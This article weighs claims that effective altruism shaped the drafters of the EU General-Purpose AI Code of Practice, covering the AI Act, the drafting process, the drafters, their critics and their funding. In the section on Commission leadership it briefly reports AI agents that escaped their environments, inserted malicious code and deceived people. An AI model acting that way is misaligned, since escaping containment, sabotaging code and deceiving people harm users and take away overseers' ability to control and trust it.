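# Claims that effective altruism influenced the drafters of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

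## The Code, its thirteen drafters and the movement they were linked to

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen outside experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, chose them and ran the process. Some critics say that drafters with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, tilted the Code towards catastrophic risks such as AI-aided weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control over AI. A related complaint about AI Office officials needs separate evidence.

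### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A company that places such a model on the EU market is a "provider". *Article 53*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision, lists providers' duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give this to the authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers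 of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their model counts as one "with systemic risk".

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out heavier duties for that category. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, a model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

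The definition of systemic risk sets two conditions, one narrow and one broad. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This wording suits dangers that appear only in such models, such as competent help with building a biological weapon. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, but it may fall on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Discrimination by a model that thousands of companies use easily meets the second condition, but it is much harder to say whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

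The Act leaves a good part of that question to codes of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Where appropriate, it should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks, and it should set out ways to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. The drafters therefore had a real choice about which risks to name, and the accusation would have little basis if they hadn't.

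Article 56 only loosely defines who writes the Code. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not mention chairs or vice-chairs. The AI Office announced those posts in its call for participants and tasked their holders with synthesising submissions from the participants and an open consultation (European Commission, 2024).

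Originally, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assessed together whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the clause on general validity has been removed. The main change is that the Board now advises instead of sharing the assessment, since the Act already defined the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The Code had passed its assessment a year earlier, and CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) dates the Commission's favourable opinion to 1 August 2025.

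### What signing does for a company

Signing the Code adds no legal duties, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time, but signing makes it easier to prove compliance. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that don't sign it, which is one reason its contents matter more than its voluntary status suggests.

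Commentators have sometimes overstated the legal benefit of following the Code. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos wrote that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the law. Article 53 reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from standards bodies. Until such a standard exists, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which is useful but weaker than a presumption of conformity.

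Most of the large developers signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

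The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That year has ended, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine providers, and Papadatos puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

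### From the call to the final text

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act came into force, and closed it on 25 August. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening plenary on 30 September. The work then went to four working groups, each with its own chair or co-chairs and vice-chairs. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, and providers had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs.

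The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, a little over six weeks after the plenary. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, by which time the text had roughly its final shape. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. That imbalance reflects the Act as well as the drafters, since Article 55 requires open-ended risk management while Article 53 mostly requires documents.

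The longest gap between versions was the four months from the third draft to the final text, which the Commission received on 10 July 2025. The Code was about ten weeks past the 2 May deadline set by Article 56, but it came before the duties began to apply on 2 August. If it had not been ready by then, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. It intends to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would come by about mid-2027.

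### The thirteen drafters

People often call all thirteen "the chairs". The Commission's own announcement of 30 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, carries the headline "Meet the Chairs" and then presents five people with that rank and eight vice-chairs. The third draft goes by the names of Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, thirteen authors in a single list without roles. The formal positions were these:

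| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency) and Alexander Peukert (copyright), co-chairs | Rishi Bommasani (transparency), Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
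| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The first group wrote what became the Transparency and Copyright chapters. Oliver directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, an AI research institute in Spain, and Peukert is a law professor in Frankfurt. Bommasani studied the societal impact of general-purpose models at Stanford, and Castets-Renard teaches law in Ottawa. A charge that the Code leans towards catastrophic risk hardly applies to these four as drafters, because the Commission describes the three chapters as "separately authored".

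The other three groups produced the Safety and Security chapter, so the accusation concerns their nine members, three of whom are chairs. Samwald is an associate professor of AI at the Medical University of Vienna. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning. Schaake is a former Member of the European Parliament and a fellow at Stanford.

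Most of the six vice-chairs were earlier in their careers than the chairs. Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she worked on standards for the most advanced models. Her doctorate had dealt with algorithmic bias. Zacherl, an independent systems designer, had helped build research teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Rajkumar, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, had co-founded that institute while advising a British minister. Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a policy non-profit in Berlin, and was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Anderljung worked on AI regulation and had been deputy director of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Reuel was a doctoral candidate in technical AI governance at Stanford. The Commission said it had selected all thirteen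 for expertise and independence, taking geography and gender into account.

Taken literally, a complaint about "the chairs" who worked on systemic risk refers to Samwald, Bengio and Schaake. It leaves out the vice-chairs, who included several of the people with the most visible careers in AI safety organisations, such as Anderljung and Privitera.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and Open Philanthropy

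Effective altruism grew out of moral philosophy and the evaluation of charities. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the sufferers live. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. The movement differs from ordinary philanthropy in its habit of comparing causes. Its adherents ask how large a problem is, how few people already work on it and how much an extra dollar would achieve, and they are willing to move money to a different cause if the answers favour it. Much of the movement's money has gone to malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

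The same reasoning can lead to a focus on AI. Suppose a programme lowers by one in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. In expectation, it saves 80,000 lives. If the best malaria charities save a life for about $5,000, the programme saves more lives per dollar as long as it costs less than $400 million. The weak point is the one-in-100,000 figure, which nobody can measure, and much of the dispute about this kind of argument is over how far to trust such numbers.

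Longtermism is a further view that many effective altruists hold and many others do not. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes it as the idea that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument for it has three steps: future people count morally, there could be enormously many of them, and people today can make their lives go better or worse. On this view, human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Critics usually dispute the third step, arguing that no one can foresee the effects of present actions over centuries. Others object that very large numbers of possible people will always outweigh the claims of actual people.

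The malaria comparison above does not count future people, so someone can treat AI catastrophe as a high priority without accepting longtermism, or effective altruism more broadly. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI after a career spent on neural networks. A drafter's concern about catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence that they belong to the movement.

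Open Philanthropy is a large American grant-maker that began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became a separate organisation in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organisation has close ties to effective altruism. For about a decade it has been one of the main funders of work on AI risk, including technical research, policy institutes and fellowships. It also funds global health, animal welfare and scientific research, so a grant alone is weak evidence of what the recipient believes.

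Asking people whether they are effective altruists is not much better, because some who share the movement's ideas or take its money avoid the label. The term has often been used as a reproach since the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran, collapsed in November 2022, and a US jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

### An older dispute about which risks come first

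Researchers were arguing about which harms of AI deserve attention long before the AI Office looked for drafters. One tradition focuses on harm that has already happened. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In the Netherlands the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system that used nationality as a factor, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. People in this tradition tend to see the danger in companies and states using AI on people who cannot easily contest it. They ask for rights, audits for bias, limits on particular uses and checks on corporate power.

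The other tradition starts from what AI systems may become able to do. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) argued that a system much more capable than people, with goals slightly different from theirs, could be impossible to correct. Later work added nearer-term dangers, above all that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The remedies this tradition proposes are tests for dangerous capabilities before release, strong security around the model and agreed points at which a developer must stop.

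The two sides argued publicly in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored exploitation and the concentration of power that were already happening. They blamed longtermism for this. In May several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed both the letter and the statement.

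This disagreement is partly about evidence, since biased systems have identifiable victims, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast. The usual reply is that a regulator who waits for proof of an irreversible event will act too late. The disagreement is also about which harms legislators should focus on. Critics from the rights tradition say that talk of extinction distracts legislators from present harms and flatters the companies whose products supposedly have such power. Their opponents answer that outside testing and incident reporting help against both kinds of harm. That is true of some measures, but a code of practice must also specify which risks a company has to look for, and prioritising one kind can leave less room for the other.

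The AI Act contains both traditions. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or scoring credit, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added those rules during the negotiations. Article 55, which requires testing of the model itself and cybersecurity protection, is much closer to what the catastrophic-risk side had asked for, even though the definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights.

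The nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter also had varied backgrounds. Schaake's book *The Tech Coup* is about the power of technology companies over democratic governments, and Ziosi worked on bias and fairness before moving to frontier standards. Judging by their short official biographies, more of the nine had worked on the safety of advanced models than on discrimination or corporate power. But the biographies only describe jobs, and a chapter on the risks of the most capable models would attract people with such jobs whatever their philosophy.

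## What was alleged and what was answered

The accusation that effective altruism influenced the Code combines four claims that need different evidence. The first is that some drafters belong to the movement or share its outlook. The second is that donors close to the movement pay the drafters or the organisations that employ them. The third is that the Code gives catastrophic risks more weight than the AI Act does. The fourth, and most serious, is that people with a common agenda captured the process, so that other drafters would have produced a different Code.

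Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A researcher may be paid by an institute with an Open Philanthropy grant and have no interest in the movement, and a committed effective altruist may write a balanced chapter. The Safety and Security chapter could also favour catastrophic risks for reasons unrelated to the drafters' beliefs, for example because the Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models, or because companies lobbied for a short list. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the chapter favours these risks and evidence of who caused it to. Different people have published parts of these claims, mostly about people other than the drafters.

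### The comment about AI Office officials

The article closest to the accusation is Luca Bertuzzi's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (2026). It appeared eight months after the Code and concerns officials in the AI Office's safety unit rather than the Code's drafters. Bertuzzi described effective altruism, which he summarised as maximising humanity's long-term wellbeing, as competing with an AI ethics tradition focused on human rights over which AI risks regulators should put first. He wrote that many officials in the unit have links to effective altruism and that its catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway", which he believed could influence how the Commission regulates AI companies.

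Bertuzzi wrote the article for MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, which labelled it as comment. In the opening, the only part that is free to read, he names no officials, gives no numbers and does not explain what counts as a link. The missing definition matters most because a link could be anything from a public pledge to give away a tenth of one's income to a past job at an institute that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. His summary of the movement also fits longtermism better than effective altruism as a whole, so an official could have a link to the movement without sharing the agenda he describes.

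The comment is about enforcement. The AI Office chose the drafters and later assessed their work, so the outlook of its staff could also have mattered in 2024 and 2025. But Bertuzzi doesn't argue this in the public part, and the officials who worked in the safety unit in March 2026 may not be the ones who picked thirteen experts in September 2024. Using the comment as evidence about the drafters would therefore require further support.

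The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly. The people whom the comment might have annoyed also seem to have said little about it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, from the same spring, summarizes five recent analyses of the Act, but not Bertuzzi's. That may only mean that few people could read past the paywall.

The Commission may also focus on catastrophic risks because its political leaders worry about them. In October, Uuk (2026) relayed a Politico report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. The EU had also backed a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for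 an international body to monitor AI safety. This doesn't show whether officials or events persuaded Virkkunen, but it makes the beliefs of one unit's staff less necessary as an explanation.

### Independence, before and after the appointments

No on-record article in the English-language press, including Politico and Euractiv, is known to accuse a named chair or vice-chair of steering the Code on behalf of effective altruism. No public statement by an MEP or trade association is known to do so either. This finding does not cover the French and German press. Contexte and Tagesspiegel both report on Brussels technology policy for specialist readers and could well have published something on the subject.

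Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer raised the issue of the drafters' independence in a Euronews opinion article in August 2024, before anyone knew who the drafters would be. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* called the future chairs and vice-chairs the "de facto pen holders" and said the criteria for their independence would be crucial to the credibility and balance of the process. Zenner ran the office of the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati.

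Zenner and Kutterer's concern came from the EU's earlier voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which it had for online companies in 2018. Many auditors of the first version thought the companies had committed to the minimum. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. So Zenner and Kutterer wanted independence mainly from industry. They expected the AI companies to "dominate the drafting process" anyway, because the AI Office had invited those companies to additional workshops.

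Zenner and Kutterer asked the AI Office to choose the drafters on merit, looking for technical, socio-technical or governance expertise together with experience of running committees. They left open what the independence criteria should be. They didn't treat the AI safety field as a threat to balance, and they noted that many of its leading experts lived outside the EU. They thought appointing a good number of internationally known people would be a win for the EU and would make it easier for foreign companies to accept the result. Kutterer was an adviser to SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management for advanced AI. The article is therefore good evidence that informed people saw how much power the drafters would have, but it offers no evidence that they feared effective altruism.

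The Commission may have answered in its September announcement, which listed independence among the reasons for its choice. When it published the final text, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) attributed the text to "13 independent experts". The drafters also described themselves as independent in the joint opening statement of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is the closest they seem to have come to a public reply, though it was written a year before Bertuzzi's comment. Neither the Commission nor the drafters said from whom the drafters were independent. Someone with no shares in an AI company and no clients in the industry is independent in the sense that Zenner and Kutterer cared about, regardless of their philosophy or who pays their salary.

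Some critics of the Code accepted the description of its drafters as independent experts, though they had a motive to dispute it. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, complained on publication day about vague testing duties and bureaucracy, yet called the drafters an independent expert commission. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations from Europe's digital sector had earlier complained about reporting obligations in an open letter on the third draft. This evidence is modest, because a press officer may have copied the Commission's wording. Still, a lobbyist who wanted a lighter Code and believed that an ideological faction had written it would have had good reason to say so.

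Safety researchers also supported the drafters. In an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025) introduced the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter favourably, by their professional work. Campos founded SaferAI, which Kutterer advised, and said the Code had largely improved on a risk management framework that SaferAI had published. Another safety researcher, commenting online on the third draft, called almost all the chairs and vice-chairs respected governance researchers, and thought it would be easier to argue that AI safety was over-represented in the EU than under-represented.

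These endorsements are reasonable evidence of competence, since the endorsers know the field. They do almost nothing to rebut the charge that one professional community had too much influence, because the endorsers belong to that community. A critic could even cite the endorsements in support of the charge.

### Google's lobbying papers

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an English-language lobbying paper, states that "members of civil society" led the working groups, which could be read as a version of the accusation. Google Germany GmbH sent the paper to Germany's finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The company is identified as the filer in *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, where lobbyists disclose what they send to Germany's parliament and government.

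On the same day the company sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which describes the groups as led by scientists and academic experts and does not mention civil society. The German description is better, because most of the thirteen worked at universities. In Brussels "civil society" usually means campaign groups and other non-profits, which fits Privitera's KIRA Center and perhaps Anderljung's GovAI. Google may have adapted the wording to its readers, or two employees may have described the same people differently. Either way, the contradiction makes the company's account weak evidence of who the drafters were.

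Neither paper mentions effective altruism or catastrophic risk. Google complained that the Code went beyond the Act, and its objections ranged from copyright rules and the disclosure of parameter counts and energy use to mandatory risk assessments by outside parties. It also asked that the list of risks reflect those that "can be effectively mitigated at the model level". A developer can train a model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen but has much less control over whether an employer uses the model to reject older applicants. A list based on Google's principle would therefore tend to include weapons and cyberattacks and leave out many kinds of discrimination, which is roughly the result that critics attribute to effective altruism. So a tilt in the text toward catastrophic risks could have come from industry, from the drafters' own convictions or from both.

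Neither the drafters nor the Commission seems to have responded publicly to the description. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says "leading global AI scientists and researchers" coordinated the process, which is consistent with Google's German paper. By then Google had committed to signing the Code, though its executive Kent Walker warned that it risked slowing AI development in Europe.

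### The charge that non-lawyers were writing law

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more serious criticism of who was drafting the code. He wrote that academics were leading the drafting, "many with no legal expertise or experience in technical standardization". He put the number of coordinating experts at ten and added that some were not European.

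Ebers compared the Code with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write under a procedure set by a 2012 regulation. The European Court of Justice treats these standards as part of EU law and requires their development to respect the rule of law. Ebers expected the Court to see the Code the same way, because the Commission would use it to interpret and enforce the Act. But the only rule for drafting the Code was Article 56, which loosely allows the AI Office to invite stakeholders. He concluded that people without legal training were defining legal expectations, with no procedural rules, input from Parliament or oversight by the member states.

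Ebers gave two main examples of the result. The third draft required providers to obtain an external assessment of systemic risks before placing a model on the market, while Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The draft also included copyright duties that he could not find in the Act or in EU copyright law, such as taking reasonable steps against products that repeatedly generate infringing content. He warned that the Code could become a "Trojan horse" for reshaping the Act according to political preferences.

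The copyright example weakens Ebers's point about legal training. Peukert and Castets-Renard, the two law professors among the thirteen, both worked on the copyright part, so if it also went too far, a lack of lawyers can't be the general explanation. The external assessment example is more relevant here. Safety researchers have long wanted outsiders to test models before release, so a critic could read the requirement as their professional agenda entering the Code without a basis in the Act. Ebers did not draw that conclusion. He wrote that he objected to the lack of procedural rules and was not questioning the drafters' technical expertise or their willingness to consider other views.

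The drafters don't appear to have answered Ebers directly, but later events removed part of the basis for his argument. The final Code keeps the external evaluations but allows exceptions, for instance if a provider can show that its model is similarly safe to one already on the market, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. Ebers had also assumed that the Code would take effect only through an implementing act, and he argued that the Commission would exceed its powers if it used one to approve the third draft without amendment. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 has since removed the provision for such an act. His question about who should write rules that regulators will treat as a benchmark remains open, and it does not depend on whether effective altruism influenced the drafters.

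### Complaints about the text, and about companies

The claim that the drafts downgraded fundamental rights is the best documented of the four, and the people who made it did not blame effective altruism. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected to the third draft's treatment of those rights while acknowledging the co-chairs' efforts. Legislators who had negotiated the Act raised the same objection. Both groups wrote to Virkkunen, which suggests that they saw the downgrading as a political decision for the Commission to correct.

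ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the view of an organisation that took part in the drafting and argued for fundamental rights. Its president, Catelijne Muller, presented its views to the working groups several times. ALLAI had objected that earlier drafts separated "selected" systemic risks from "other" ones and put fundamental rights in the lesser category. In its judgement, the final text resolved this concern by dropping the distinction and making fundamental rights part of the process by which companies identify risks. The final text still singles out four risks for particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

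ALLAI's remaining complaints don't fit the idea of a contest between present harms and speculative ones. Its strongest objection was that companies may decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable. ALLAI could not see when it would be right to release a model with a demonstrated ability to ease the development of such weapons, evade human control or scale up discrimination. It listed all three in one sentence and wanted stricter rules on each. It came closest to criticising the drafters' field when it remarked that emerging best practices in AI safety often leave out fundamental rights or treat them as a merely technical matter. That criticism is about professional habits and would apply equally to safety engineers with no connection to effective altruism.

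ALLAI attributed the Code's approach to the AI companies. It wrote that the safety frameworks and model reports the Code requires "effectively formalise existing industry practices", and cited the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written for themselves. Those policies concentrate on severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so drafters who started from them would have inherited that emphasis whatever they believed. Critics of effective altruism could reply that the movement's ideas had influenced some of the same companies. In that case, the ideas would have reached the Code through industry practice, and the drafters' personal ties would matter less.

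Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the MEPs who co-chair the European Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final text as a "compromise" that gives a necessary first layer of protection, although Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* adds that they feared for its implementation. Their approval partly answers the charge that the text was tilted, especially coming from Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, but neither MEP was addressing the drafters' ties. In the spring of 2026, Viktoria Henkemeier and Samuel Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, criticised the Code for not classifying gender-based discrimination and violence as systemic risks.

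The published accusations of regulatory capture concern companies. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology firms had enjoyed "structural advantages". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. De La Feld (2025) reported that Reporters Without Borders had already left the consultations over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry". In the scholarly literature, Flores Moleón (2026) also warns of regulatory capture in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, which analyses how the EU divides responsibility with large technology firms.

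Chatham House noted that some civil society groups accused both "the Code's architects" and the AI Office of favouring American technology companies, so the drafters did face a public accusation of partiality, but towards industry. The two campaign groups also prepared a formal complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Euronews (2025) reported that they directed it at the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, which the AI Office had hired to support the drafting. The absence of the thirteen drafters from the complaint should not be given much weight, because both groups specialise in corporate lobbying and do not usually look for conflicts arising from a philanthropic foundation's grants.

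Chatham House defended the process as transparent and inclusive, and reported that others had called its speed and technical difficulty barriers to entry. Its long list of criticisms includes copyright, competitiveness and the hostility of the US government, but not effective altruism. Chatham House also proposed that the AI Office work with the drafters on a public report about the design of the process, which would have given the drafters a chance to answer their critics. The report would have covered which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies.

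### The attacks from Washington

By the autumn of 2026, "effective altruism" had become a term of abuse in American politics. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a mid-September post by the US Department of War: "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

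These officials meant people who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, many of whom work at the leading AI companies. The administration opposed new regulation because it feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that depended on AI shares. Forlini describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The campaign does not seem to have worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

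The attacks contain no allegation about the Code or its drafters, and they came more than a year after the Code appeared. They are relevant to how the label "effective altruism" is understood. Officials who want fewer rules for AI and European advocates who want more protection for fundamental rights now both use it to describe an opponent, although their remedies are incompatible. One complaint from the officials is that catastrophic risk is a pretext for regulation, while the advocates complain that it crowds out better regulation. Evidence for one complaint does not support the other, so a reader told that "critics" object to effective altruism in AI policy needs to know which critics are meant.

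### AlgorithmWatch's case, and the question of money

A year before the Pentagon's campaign, the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch had placed effective altruism on the other side of American politics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its allied political activity, "especially from the current US administration". That political claim looks less plausible now, but the philosophical argument has held up better and is the fullest European statement of why effective altruism in AI policy might be a problem.

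The criticism has three parts. The first is that talk of superintelligence treats a speculative technology as inevitable, which shifts the debate from whether anyone should build it to how society should prepare for it. The second is the familiar objection that huge numbers of future people outweigh every present concern in calculations that count them. Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities in such calculations are experts' personal judgements, not frequencies from repeated trials such as coin flips. The third is that these calculations look neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but give less weight to dignity and justice, which are hard to quantify.

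AlgorithmWatch's best example is a causal chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracy then fails to coordinate a response to an existential threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as an AI system with the wrong goals. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. If they are right about this path, someone who cared only about catastrophe would still have reason to protect fundamental rights in a code on systemic risk.

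The argument has less force against a drafter than against a longtermist philosopher. It depends on future generations outweighing other considerations, and people can worry about AI catastrophe without being longtermists. Drafters would also find it hard to avoid rough probabilities, because under Article 56, measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and there are no past frequencies for the first misuse of a new kind of model. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermist concerns are convenient for companies because they do not threaten current business models. Google's lobbying against mandatory outside risk assessments suggests that at least some measures against catastrophic risk do burden companies.

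AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) does not apply its account of effective altruism to the Code or accuse the drafters of anything. Its definition of the movement is unfriendly and includes "a narrow view of human reason", which few adherents would accept. That definition would be hard to apply to the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter without asking them.

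The position paper is more concrete about money, but its examples come from outside the drafting of the Code. Müller and Spielkamp write that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, after which Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Press reports in 2023 described similar placements of other fellows in Washington. In those cases critics could name the donor, the programme and the office. Nobody appears to have published comparable details for any of the Code's thirteen drafters, so the claim about donors' money contains no specific charge they could answer.

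## Who employed and funded the drafters

At least two of the thirteen drafters worked for or founded organizations funded by donors who prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Markus Anderljung's employer, GovAI, received about $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy during the drafting. Yoshua Bengio raised money from Open Philanthropy and similar donors for LawZero, a research non-profit he launched five weeks before the Code came out. A third drafter, Daniel Privitera, ran a small think tank with one large donor whose own backers are unclear. The funding of the other ten has not been established.

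A count also depends on which donors are included. Open Philanthropy funds malaria nets as well as AI research, so only grants from its programme on risks from advanced AI are relevant. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has similar priorities, as do the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which began with his money), and Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors). This group can fairly be called "catastrophic-risk donors", which describes what they fund without implying that they or the people they fund are effective altruists.

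| Drafter | Main post during the drafting | Money from catastrophic-risk donors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Not established |
| Alexander Peukert | Goethe University Frankfurt | Not established |
| Rishi Bommasani | Stanford University | Not established |
| Céline Castets-Renard | University of Ottawa | Not established |
| Matthias Samwald | Medical University of Vienna | Not established |
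| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Not established |
| Alexander Zacherl | Independent | Not established |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila; LawZero from June 2025 | Part of LawZero's first $30 million |
| Daniel Privitera | KIRA Center | None identified, but one large donor is unclear |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | University of Cambridge (doctorate) | Not established |
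| Marietje Schaake | Stanford University | Not established |
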